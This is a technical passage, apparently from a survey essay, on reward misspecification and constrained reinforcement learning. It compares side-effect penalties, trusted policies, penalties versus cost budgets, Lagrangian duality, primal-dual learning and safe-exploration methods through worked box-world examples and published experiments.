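In all four environments, training on the written reward alone led to a policy worse than the trusted one, and adding the penalty led to a policy better than the trusted one. In the traffic and glucose environments, the penalised agent closed about 85% of the gap between the trusted policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic environment, where the written reward omits political cost, it closed only 11%. An agent that has to stay near the trusted policy can't get close to the best policy if the two are very different, but one environment can't establish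 a pattern.

The method limits changes in how often the agent visits each state, as well as changes in its actions. Developers commonly limit changes in actions when they train language models on human feedback, but small changes can add up. In the glucose environment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time acted much like the trusted policy, yet it led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Limiting only changes in actions gave slightly worse results there than the trusted policy did.

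### Features missing from the agent's description

A feature that the designer forgot may still be visible to the agent. In the harder lava experiment, Alice built no lava indicator, but lava produced different readings from dirt, and the robot could use that difference. A robot cannot detect a rug, however, if its description of the room is the same with or without one.

Inverse reward design can't help in that case, because every candidate reward scores the two rooms alike. A side-effect penalty doesn't help either, because a clean rug and a dirty one are the same state to the robot. The penalty might help if the dirt later had an effect the robot could measure, such as making its wheels slip. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few auxiliary rewards related to the task would still make an agent cautious when it sees only part of its environment, but *Conservative Agency* doesn't test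 this. A robot also can't ask about a feature it has no description of. Zhang and colleagues state that someone has to supply the features, and that the person answering has to understand them.

A trusted policy can offer some protection because it may reflect things the agent can't observe. Suppose the policy comes from a person who can see the rug and steers the robot around it every day. If the rug never moves, the policy never enters the cells it covers. An agent that stays close to the policy will avoid those cells too, even though its own description of the world doesn't include the rug.

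This fails if the rug moves. Suppose the rug is on the left on half of all days and on the right on the other half, and the person always takes the clear side. In the robot's description, the trusted policy goes left half the time and right the other half. A robot that chooses a side by tossing a coin each morning matches it exactly, with a χ² of zero, but dirties the rug on half of all days. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that hidden performance depends only on the states and actions in the agent's description.

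## Should a discovered requirement become a penalty or a constraint?

Once a designer knows that jammed boxes matter, they can add a penalty or a constraint to the agent's problem. A penalty subtracts λ points from the reward for each unit of cost, so the agent still faces an ordinary MDP. A constraint leaves the reward unchanged and adds a cost budget d, which makes the problem a constrained MDP.

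### One penalty, two budgets

With Gallego's scores for the box world, a penalty of λ for jamming the box lowers the value of the short route from 45 to 45 − λ and leaves the detour at 43. Any λ above 2 therefore makes the detour the best policy, so the penalty has the same effect as a ban.

A large enough penalty can do this in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, if at least one policy has zero cost. Let δ again be the visible points that the best zero-cost policy gives up, and let c be the smallest expected cost of any deterministic policy that violates the requirement. If λ is above δ/c, every such policy loses more than δ points to the penalty and falls behind the best safe one. Choosing at random doesn't help the agent, for reasons given below. In the box world, δ is 2 and c is 1, so any λ above 2 is enough. If the short route jammed the box in only one episode in a thousand,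 λ would have to be above 2,000.

Now suppose the designer accepts a jammed box in a quarter of all episodes, perhaps because a worker has time to free that many. If the agent takes the short route with probability p, it earns 43 + 2p points on average and has an expected cost of p. The best policy within the budget has p = 0.25 and earns 43.5. With a penalty, the agent instead maximises

43 + (2 − λ)p

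| Penalty λ | Best p | Visible reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1 | 45 | 1 |
| Exactly 2 | Any | 43 to 45 | 0 to 1 |
| Above 2 | 0 | 43 | 0 |

No value of λ makes p = 0.25 the only optimum. When λ is 2, every mixture ties, so an agent that jams the box every time scores as well as one that keeps to the budget. The designer could settle for λ = 3 here and lose only half a point, but other problems have no such fallback.

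### Watching two regions

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to monitor two regions, R1 and R2. The only other state is a third location, R0. From R0 the agent must move to R1 or R2, and from either region it can stay or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R1 and at least a third in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0.

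The three shares of time add up to one, so R0 can get at most a third, and the best outcome is a third for each state. Suppose the agent moves from R0 to R1 with probability q and stays in R1 with probability a. In the long run it enters R1 as often as it leaves, so

(share of R0) × q = (share of R1) × (1 − a)

If the shares are equal, a = 1 − q. By the same reasoning, the agent must stay in R2 with probability q. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use q = ½, a fair coin toss in every state, but any q strictly between 0 and 1 works. A deterministic policy always fails because the agent moves from R0 to the same region every time and never visits the other one.

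To turn this into an ordinary MDP, the designer gives the agent 1 point for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. The weights are bonuses because the requirements are minimums. The table covers every case in which λ₁ is at least λ₂. The other cases are the same with R1 and R2 swapped.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Time in R0 | Time in R1 | Time in R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
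| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between R0 and R1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | Return to R0 every second step | ½ | The two regions share ½ | |
| λ₂ < λ₁ = 1 | Anything that avoids R2 | Up to ½ | The rest | 0 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Stay in R1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Stay in either region | 0 | The two regions share all the time | |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Anything | Any | Any | Any |

In the first four rows, at least one region gets less than a third of the agent's time. In the fifth, an agent could pick a region at random and stay there forever. This would meet both minimums on average, but the agent would spend no time in R0, and in any one run it would leave a region unwatched. Only weights of exactly 1 allow the right policy. Every state then gives 1 point per step, so all policies have the same average reward and the agent has no reason to prefer the right one.

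### Why randomness matters

Both examples fail because an MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. To see why, suppose an optimal policy tosses a coin to choose between actions a and b in some state. If one action led to a higher expected return, always choosing it would beat tossing the coin, so a and b must be equally good. The agent can therefore always choose a. Repeating this for each state gives a deterministic policy with the same return.

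With a budget, the agent sometimes has to choose at random. In the box world, it must do so because always taking the short route would exceed the budget and never taking it would leave the budget unused.

If each policy is plotted as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis, the points fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. Maximising reward minus λ times cost means sliding a line of slope λ upwards until it last touches the polygon, either at a corner or along a whole edge. A budget is a vertical line, which can cross an edge anywhere between two corners. In the box world, the edge from (0, 43) to (1, 45) has slope 2, and the budget crosses it at (0.25, 43.5).

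The argument also applies to rewards that are not weighted sums of the original ones. For any reward R(s, a) in the monitoring problem, some deterministic policy is optimal, and that policy neglects a region.

Designers may not want a random policy. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, points out that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomness in products such as websites and self-driving cars. Pseudorandom numbers can make the behaviour reproducible, but a random decision is still hard to explain or justify. However, the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best random one, and finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. For random policies with a common discount factor, the same problem can be solved efficiently as a linear program.

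Szepesvári proves the hardness result with a route-planning puzzle in which an agent moves between N cities along one-way roads. The agent gets a point each time it leaves its home city, with a discount factor of ½. If it returns home every m steps, its discounted total is 1/(1 − ½ᵐ). Two constraints require this total to be exactly 1/(1 − ½ᴺ), so the agent must return every N steps. A deterministic policy can't visit a city twice before returning home, so it has to visit every city once. Finding such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem.

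### The right multiplier can give the wrong policy

The usual way to connect penalties and constraints is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. When λ is positive, it lowers L for policies whose cost is above the budget and raises L for those whose cost is below it. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach for a given λ. A policy that keeps to the budget has L(π, λ) ≥ J_R(π), so g(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward within the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this bound as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward within the budget.

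For the box world with a budget of 0.25, the bounds are:

| λ | Best p | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45 |
| 1 | 1 | 44.25 |
| 2 | Any | 43.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 43.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 44 |

The lowest bound is 43.5, exactly what the best policy within the budget earns, so the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this is true in general if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. This was not obvious, because mixing the action probabilities of two policies doesn't in general mix their returns, and many optimisation problems with this property have a duality gap. The proof instead averages how often the best policy for a budget d₁ and the best policy for a budget d₂ visit each state and action. Some policy has exactly these average frequencies, and its reward and cost are the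 averages of theirs. The best reward for the budget halfway between d₁ and d₂ is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards. Weighted averages give the corresponding result for every other budget between them, so the best reward is a concave function of the budget and the duality gap is zero.

The best multiplier is the slope of the best achievable reward as a function of the budget d. In the box world, that reward is 43 + 2d for budgets between 0 and 1, so raising the budget increases the reward by 2 points per unit.

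Policies are usually represented by neural networks, which can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that a network loses almost nothing if it can approximate policies closely enough. If its action probabilities differ from a policy's by at most ε in total in every state, its visit frequencies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.001 in action probabilities can become a difference of 0.1 in visit frequencies. The network therefore has to be more precise when distant rewards matter more.

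A zero gap means only that the two problems have the same best value, so a designer who finds the right λ and solves the resulting ordinary MDP may still get a policy that breaks the constraint. At λ = 2 in the box world, L is 43.5 for every p, including the policy that always jams the box. In the monitoring problem, the right weights, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, give the correct best value, ⅓, but don't identify a policy that achieves it. As the same four researchers explain in their later paper on the monitoring problem, every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but policies that break the constraints may do so too. The multiplier identifies the right policy only when the maximiser is unique.

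Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each option a third of the time, Alice gets the same average result whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Her only safe strategy is to randomise as he does, although she can't work this out from her payoffs against his current strategy alone. In the box world, always jamming the box is a best response to λ = 2, but it exceeds the budget, so a higher λ would lower the agent's score. Never jamming the box leaves budget unused, so a lower λ would lower the agent's score. Only p = 0.25 leaves no reason to change λ. The designer therefore needs the budget to choose among the tied policies.

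### Memory removes the obstacle

The monitoring agent needs randomness only because it can't remember where it has been. With memory, it can repeat this cycle:

R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2

The agent spends two of every six steps in each state, which meets both targets exactly. At R0 it has to remember which region it visited last, and in each region it has to remember whether it has already stayed for a second step. If the state includes the agent's position in the cycle, a reward of 1 point for each correct next step makes this behaviour the only optimal one.

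The box world needs a counter that runs across episodes. If the state records each episode's position in a group of four, the designer can subtract 10 points for a jammed box in the first three episodes and nothing in the fourth. One route is then strictly better in each episode, so the agent doesn't need to choose at random. It takes the short route every fourth episode, which earns an average of 43.5 points with an average cost of 0.25.

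In both cases, though, the designer has to work out the solution before writing the reward. A requirement such as "a third of the time in each region" doesn't specify the six-step cycle, and in a larger problem nobody could write down such a cycle. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this by adding the multipliers to the state, where the multipliers track how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement.

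Memory can also make an agent predictable. An intruder who learned the six-step cycle would know exactly when each region was unwatched, whereas a random policy has no fixed schedule to learn.

### What can a reward express?

These examples are relevant to an older debate about Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

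*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea by defining a task without mentioning reward, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, and the paper proves that each type of task includes some that no such reward can express.

One of their examples has two states and requires the agent to take a different action in each. A robot in a corridor with two sections faces an equivalent problem if it may keep to the left or to the right but must not switch sides. A reward for this task would have to make left–left and right–right equally good and both better than the mixed routes. But each section contributes its own reward, so

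J(left–left) + J(right–right) = J(left–right) + J(right–left)

If the two acceptable routes are optimal, the two mixed routes must be optimal too. For the same reason, no reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose state is only the agent's coordinates. Recording the robot's first choice in the state solves the corridor problem, as memory solved the monitoring problem.

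Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. The problem therefore isn't confined to hand-picked examples. But random sets of policies are not much like the tasks that designers specify, so these results don't show how often the problem matters in practice.

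*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards, a weighted sum of those rewards can too. A rule of the form "maximise one reward once another reaches a threshold" is not a weighted sum, so no single reward can express it, except in a few degenerate cases. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of problems that includes constrained MDPs. That result covers only rewards that stay the same over time, so it doesn't rule out a reward that changes as the agent learns or acts.

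Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, which is more demanding than requiring it to put the right policy first. If only the best policy mattered, a reward could be found to make any deterministic policy optimal. They argue that the ranking of the other policies matters too, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment.

In the box world, for example, suppose the designer wants a ban and chooses λ = 3, enough to make the detour optimal. A clumsy agent that takes the detour but wastes eight steps scores 35, while one that jams the box scores 42. A learner that hasn't yet found an efficient detour therefore has a reason to jam the box. The penalty has to exceed 10 for the clumsy agent to score higher than the one that jams the box, and 145 for an agent that stands still for all 100 steps to do so.

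Even a huge penalty can't reproduce the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate exempt the case in which no policy exceeds the threshold because, they say, no policy then satisfies the constraint. But under a ban, a policy with exactly zero cost does satisfy it. Suppose one agent takes the efficient detour half the time, another takes the clumsy detour half the time, and both jam the box otherwise. They violate the ban equally, so they tie under Skalse and Abate's rule, which ranks violators by cost alone. Any reward that prefers the efficient detour to the clumsy one must also prefer the mixture that contains it, so it can't reproduce the tie.

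### Are budgets irrational?

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The preferences are over probability distributions of histories. They must cover every pair of options (completeness) and must not be circular (transitivity). Under the third axiom, independence, if you prefer A to B, you must also prefer a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the alternative is the same. Under the fourth, continuity, if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. These four are the classical axioms of expected utility. Under the fifth, adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it.

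Abel and colleagues' two-state task violates the fifth axiom. In the corridor version, a robot should continue on whichever side it starts on, so changing the first step reverses the preference between left and right.

Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that constrained MDPs can violate independence and continuity. The box world with a budget of 0.25 does the same. The designer prefers the detour to the short route because the short route exceeds the budget. The designer then chooses between two plans that both take the detour 75% of the time. For the other 25%, the first plan also takes the detour, while the second takes the short route. The designer prefers the second plan because it is within the budget and earns 43.5 points instead of 43. Independence forbids this reversal of the original preference.

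Let A be that second plan, B the detour and C the short route. The designer prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. No such mixture exists, because A alone is better than B, and any mixture containing C, however little, overruns the budget and is worse than B.

These theorems are consistent with one another. A budget can't be written as a Markov reward on the original state, and Bowling and colleagues identify which axioms it breaks. Researchers still disagree about whether a designer should have preferences that violate them.

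The case against constraints is that the permitted 25% looks arbitrary in any individual case. When the agent randomly selects the short route, it jams a box that the designer would rather have kept free, and the only justification is that it might have taken the detour. A budget does make sense if the harm depends on the total. If a worker can free one box in four, the boxes within that quota do little damage and the ones beyond it stay stuck. But the designer could then treat the worker as part of the environment and penalise only the boxes that the worker doesn't free. Such a preference can satisfy the axioms over a longer history, in which case the budget was a convenient summary of a more detailed reward. I would probably make mistakes writing that detailed reward for anything larger than a grid.

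### Limits and prices

A practical advantage of a budget is that people can read and check it. "At most one jammed box in four episodes" means the same to a designer, a customer and an inspector, and an agent that jams 310 boxes in 1,000 test episodes exceeds the limit of 250. A penalty of 2 points has no such meaning on its own. In the box world, it is the threshold between jamming the box and taking the detour only because the detour is two steps longer. If a new wall made the detour six steps longer, an agent with a penalty of 3 would go back to jamming every box, although nobody had changed the reward.

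Paternain and colleagues note that the weight on a requirement has no straightforward relation to how well the final policy meets it, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add that suitable weights depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know.

A designer who sets a very large penalty to be safe can make the agent abandon the task. Suppose that even the careful detour jams the box in 1% of episodes. Any penalty λ above 14,300 then makes standing still, at −100 points, score higher than doing the task. A constraint that allows jams in up to 2% of episodes would permit the detour.

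The difference between a penalty and a constraint grows when one agent works in several environments. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. Suppose a shortcut in room A saves 2 points and jams the box 40% of the time, while a shortcut in room B saves 10 points and always jams it. The designer allows an expected cost of at most 0.5 in each room and wants a deterministic policy, so the agent should take the shortcut in A and the detour in B. A penalty of λ per jam produces the right choice in A only if λ is below 5, and in B only if λ is above 10. No single λ meets both conditions, but the same budget of 0.5 produces the right choice in both rooms.

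In the same two rooms, a penalty is the better choice if each jammed box needs repairs worth exactly 8 points. The shortcut in A then saves 2 points but causes 3.2 points of damage on average, so the agent should avoid it. The shortcut in B saves 10 points and causes 8 points of damage, so the agent should take it. A penalty of 8 leads to the right choice in both rooms, while the budget leads to the wrong choice in both. When hidden performance is the visible reward minus a known amount for each violation, the designer should use that amount as the penalty. Repair costs provide such an amount, but for injuries or loss of control, a designer is more likely to know what limit to set than how many delivery points one violation is worth.

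A budget doesn't remove the need to retrain when conditions change, because the policy that meets it still depends on the environment. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which scores 0 on the constraint, or move right, which scores −1. An agent that starts on the right scores 1. The average must be at least zero, so starts on the right can offset moves from the left. If 60% of episodes start on the left, the agent may move right in up to two thirds of those episodes. If the share rises to 80%, it may do so in only a quarter, and the old policy would average −⅓. The threshold of zero is still right, however, and testing the old policy against it under the new conditions would reveal the violation.

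## How does constrained learning enforce a requirement?

Once the designer has specified a cost function and a budget, the agent must find the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the budget. A computer can find this policy exactly when the problem is small. In larger problems, a learning algorithm searches by trial and error, and some of the policies it tries may break the requirement.

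### Exact solutions for small problems

Let x_h(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h of an episode. Like the visit frequencies discussed earlier, these probabilities make expected reward and expected cost linear, so the designer can treat the whole problem as a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly:

maximise the sum of R(s, a) x_h(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, subject to

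- the sum of C(s, a) x_h(s, a) is at most d
- at step 1, the probabilities for each state add up to the chance that an episode starts there
- at every later step, the probabilities for state s add up to the chance of arriving there, which is the sum of x_{h−1}(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) over all s′ and a′
- no probability is negative

Here P(s | s′, a′) is the chance that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Dividing each probability by the total for its state then gives the policy:

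π_h(a | s) = x_h(s, a) / (sum of x_h(s, b) over all actions b)

The two rooms of the previous section make a small example. The shortcut in room A saves 2 points and jams the box 40% of the time, while the shortcut in room B saves 10 points and always jams it. Suppose half of all episodes take place in each room, and the designer allows 0.6 jams per episode on average across both. Let x_A be the probability that an episode takes place in A and the robot uses the shortcut, and define x_B in the same way. The robot maximises 2x_A + 10x_B subject to

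0.4x_A + x_B ≤ 0.6, with x_A and x_B between 0 and 0.5

The shortcut in B saves 10 points per jam and the one in A saves 5, so the robot uses its budget in B first. Setting x_B = 0.5 uses 0.5 of the budget, and the remaining 0.1 allows x_A = 0.25. Dividing both values by 0.5 shows that the robot always takes the shortcut in B and takes it half the time in A. With a single budget, there is always a best policy that randomises in at most one state at one step, because a corner of the linear programme has no more non-zero probabilities than binding equations.

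Linear programming needs the transition probabilities and a complete list of states. In a 10-by-10 box world, the agent and the box each have about 100 possible positions. With four actions and 100 steps, the program has about 4 million variables, and a second box would raise that to 400 million. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, call linear programming impractical at scale for this reason. The probabilities x are still useful in learning algorithms for small problems. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add the next state as a third index, so the same variables describe both the policy and the transitions the agent has yet to learn.

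### Raising and lowering the multiplier

Most learning methods for larger problems start from the Lagrangian. They alternate between two updates, which is why researchers call them primal-dual methods. The primal update improves the policy on the reward R − λC for the present multiplier λ. The dual update then changes the multiplier according to how much the policy overspent:

λ_new = max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

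The multiplier λ increases when a policy exceeds the budget and decreases when the policy stays below it. A higher λ penalizes violations more heavily in the next round. The step size η sets how quickly λ changes.

This example uses the box world with a budget of 0.25, a step size of 0.9 and a multiplier λ that starts at zero. For simplicity, we assume that the agent finds the best route for the current multiplier in every round. As before, it takes the short route when λ is below 2 and the detour when λ is above 2.

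| Round | λ | Route | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 1 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.675 | Short | 1 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.35 | Short | 1 | 2.025 |
| 4 | 2.025 | Detour | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | Short | 1 | 2.475 |
| 6 | 2.475 | Detour | 0 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 2.25 | Detour | 0 | 2.025 |
| 8 | 2.025 | Detour | 0 | 1.8 |

Rounds 5 to 8 then repeat forever. Over each cycle the agent jams one box in four and earns 43.5 points on average, which is the best result within the budget. But it never uses the best policy, which takes the short route with 25% probability every time. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets an agent that always jams the box or one that never does.

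The agent also exceeds its budget before it settles, jamming four boxes in the first eight rounds when the budget allows two. As long as the multiplier λ doesn't hit zero, it equals the step size η times the total excess so far. After round 8, λ is 1.8, and dividing by η = 0.9 gives the excess of 2 boxes. Since λ never rises above 2.475, the total excess can't be more than 2.75 boxes, no matter how long the agent runs. With a step size of 0.09, however, the agent would jam the box 30 times in a row before it first took the detour.

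With a budget of zero, the multiplier can never fall, because cost is never negative. In this example, the agent jams three boxes as the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.9, 1.8 and then 2.7, and the agent takes the detour from then on. But if even the careful detour jams the box in 1% of episodes, as in the previous section, the multiplier keeps rising by 0.009 per round. After about 1.6 million rounds it passes 14,300, and the agent then does best by standing still.

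### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the policy keep switching and use this in their algorithm. During training, the agent practises with many values of the multiplier λ and learns a single policy π(s, λ), which gives the best action for each combination of state and multiplier. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with one extra input per constraint. During deployment, the multiplier starts at zero and changes according to the update rule, and the agent takes the action that π gives for the current state and multiplier.

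In the box world, the trained policy takes the short route if the multiplier λ is below 2 and the detour otherwise. The policy needs no further learning in use, and changes in λ make it take the short route one time in four.

They prove a guarantee for an agent that runs without end:

- With probability one, the long-run average of each constrained quantity meets its limit.
- The expected long-run average reward is at least the best possible value minus ηB²/2, where B is the furthest that a constrained quantity can be from its limit in one step.

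If each episode in the box world counts as one step, B is 0.75 and the reward can fall short by at most 0.25 points. A smaller η reduces this shortfall but slows the agent's response when it exceeds the limit.

The theorem needs three assumptions. Some policy must satisfy every limit with a margin, which rules out a budget of zero. The constrained quantities must be bounded. The average that the agent measures between two multiplier updates must be an unbiased estimate of its policy's long-run average. This third assumption can fail when the agent updates the multiplier every few steps, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove another version for sufficiently long gaps between updates. That version has a slightly weaker reward guarantee and requires an extra condition on the dual problem.

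They compared making the multiplier part of the state with an ordinary primal-dual method on the problem of watching two regions. Under the ordinary method, the multiplier for one region passed the value at which the policy should switch around round 382,000, but the policy changed only around round 390,000, because the agent had to relearn what to do. In the meantime, the multiplier and the shortfall in watching that region both kept growing. When the multiplier was part of the state, the policy switched at once.

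In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four targets. The agent had no other reward, so the test shows that the method can meet such targets but doesn't measure how much reward is lost by meeting them.

The method depends on measuring cost after training ends. The multiplier can respond to a jammed box only if something in the warehouse detects and reports jammed boxes. A designer who can measure cost only in the laboratory could instead save the policies from many rounds of training and pick one at random for each episode. In the box world, picking among the policies from rounds 5 to 8 gives exactly the right mixture. With neural networks, this means storing every version, because averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour.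 In small problems, Li and colleagues instead average the probabilities x and convert the result back into one policy.

### Small steps towards the budget

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, imposes the budget as a constraint on every policy update instead of using a slowly changing penalty weight. It uses discounted totals and estimates the cost advantage, A_C(s, a), which is how much more cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s than if it follows its current policy there.

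From the present policy π_k, the algorithm looks for the new policy π with the highest estimated reward, subject to two limits:

J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C under π) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

distance between π and π_k ≤ δ

The left side of the first limit estimates the new policy's total cost from data that the old policy collected. This estimate is accurate only if the two policies are similar, so the second limit bounds the distance between them. If no policy within that distance meets the budget, the algorithm leaves the reward out of one update and only reduces cost.

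Suppose the agent in the box world takes the short route half the time, and an update may change this probability by at most 0.1. The probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.25, and stays there. This method can settle on the right random policy, unlike the primal-dual method above, because each update solves a small constrained problem instead of a penalised one.

The new policy's cost can still exceed the budget, by up to

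√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 1,400ε. If ε is 0.01, the bound permits an overrun of 14, so it offers little protection in long tasks. Sampling adds another error. An agent that jams exactly 25% of boxes will typically jam between 21 and 29 in a batch of 100, and the algorithm sees only the batch.

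Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, became the usual benchmark for such methods. Its robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards, including fragile vases. In the first comparison, standard algorithms with an adjustable multiplier kept to the limit better than constrained policy optimisation, reversing an earlier result. The approximations in constrained policy optimisation had removed the theoretical advantage of solving a constrained problem at every update.

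### Describing behaviour by limits

Designers can also use constraints to specify ordinary good behaviour. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) required a video game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time.

The researchers first tried to enforce the requirements with fixed penalties. They chose seven possible weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and many also navigated well. With two requirements, two of the 49 agents did both, and with all three, none of the 343 did.

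The designer can give each behaviour an indicator cost, which is 1 on a step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a rate between 0 and 1, such as touching lava on at most 1% of steps. Training adjusts the Lagrange multipliers automatically. The designer can choose this limit directly, whereas with other cost functions researchers have often had to train an unconstrained agent first to find a sensible threshold.

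But a rate per step can fall without any reduction in harm. An agent whose 100-step journey includes three steps in lava has a rate of 3%. If it spends another 200 steps on safe ground, the rate falls to 1%, although it has still taken three steps in lava. A designer who cares about the number of lava steps should limit that number per episode.

Roy and colleagues tested what happens when the agent can't meet a limit by requiring it never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew without bound, the agent's estimates of future reward diverged and its performance collapsed. Performance did not recover when they replaced the limit with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. They therefore rescale the weights on the reward and the constraints so that they add up to one. A multiplier of 2 then becomes a weight of 2/3 on cost and 1/3 on reward, which preserves the trade-off. This keeps training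 stable, but the agent still can't meet an impossible limit.

The other difficulty arose when five feasible constraints were applied together. The agent learned to obey all five but never learned to reach the goal, because every path from idling to useful behaviour passed through policies that broke some limit. Roy and colleagues added a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then broke the other limits for a while, learned to navigate, and came back within them. Such temporary violations are acceptable in a game, but a physical robot would cause damage while it learned.

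#### Dropping the task reward

If reaching the goal can be written as a constraint, the designer may not need a reward. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to zero and describes the whole task with constraints. Each constraint limits the probability of an event or the average of a measured value, either at a chosen time step or over the whole episode.

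In one experiment, a Sony robot with six telescopic legs learned to stand up. One group of constraints requires each joint to end within 0.001 radians or 0.001 metres of its target. Others forbid falling over, touching the floor with the body and swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second, and the last requires the body to end level. The table gives averages over ten simulated runs as these constraints were added one at a time.

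| Constraints | Pose score | Body contact | Fastest joint (rad/s) | Final roll and pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falling | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.9° and 5.7° |
| + body contact | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 | 6.9° and 3.8° |
| + leg swing | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 | 3.8° and 4.7° |
| + level body | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.06° and 0.06° |

The second row is a clear case of a missing requirement. The robot ends in nearly the right pose and hardly touches the floor, but it swings a leg at more than four times the safe speed. The pose score doesn't reflect this problem, and even falls slightly when the designers add the leg constraint that fixes it. The fastest joint speed tripled between the first two rows, so forbidding body contact may also have made the swinging worse, though ten runs are too few to be sure. An agent can meet one constraint by letting any unconstrained quantity get worse.

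The table also shows that enforcement is approximate. The designers set the limit on body contact at zero, but the final policy still has a contact rate of 0.6%.

The trained policy worked on the physical robot from all 19 starting positions, with no further training. In simulation, policies trained with five hand-written reward functions failed to bring the robot to the upright pose, but Ishihara and colleagues don't rule out that another reward could. The learning algorithm also mattered, since two of the four constrained methods they tried never learned the task.

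This approach suits tasks with a clear standard of "good enough". With a zero reward, all policies that satisfy every limit score the same. Ishihara and colleagues give "walk as fast as possible" as an example of a task that still needs a reward.

### Keeping to the budget while learning

All the methods so far may exceed the budget during training. This hardly matters in a simulator, but an agent that learns in the real world needs an additional safeguard, which in recent work is usually a policy already known to be safe.

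*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that lets an agent try out a new policy but hands control to a safe policy before the cost budget runs out. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to the cost it expects if the agent takes that action and then follows the safe policy. The estimate of future cost is deliberately pessimistic and grows when the agent is unsure how its environment works. If the total is below the budget, the new policy may act.

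For example, suppose the cost budget is 5, the agent has already accumulated a cost of 3, and there is no discounting. If the pessimistic estimate of an action's future cost is 1.5, the total is 4.5 and the agent can take the action. If the estimate is 2.5, the total is 5.5, which exceeds the budget, so the safe policy takes over.

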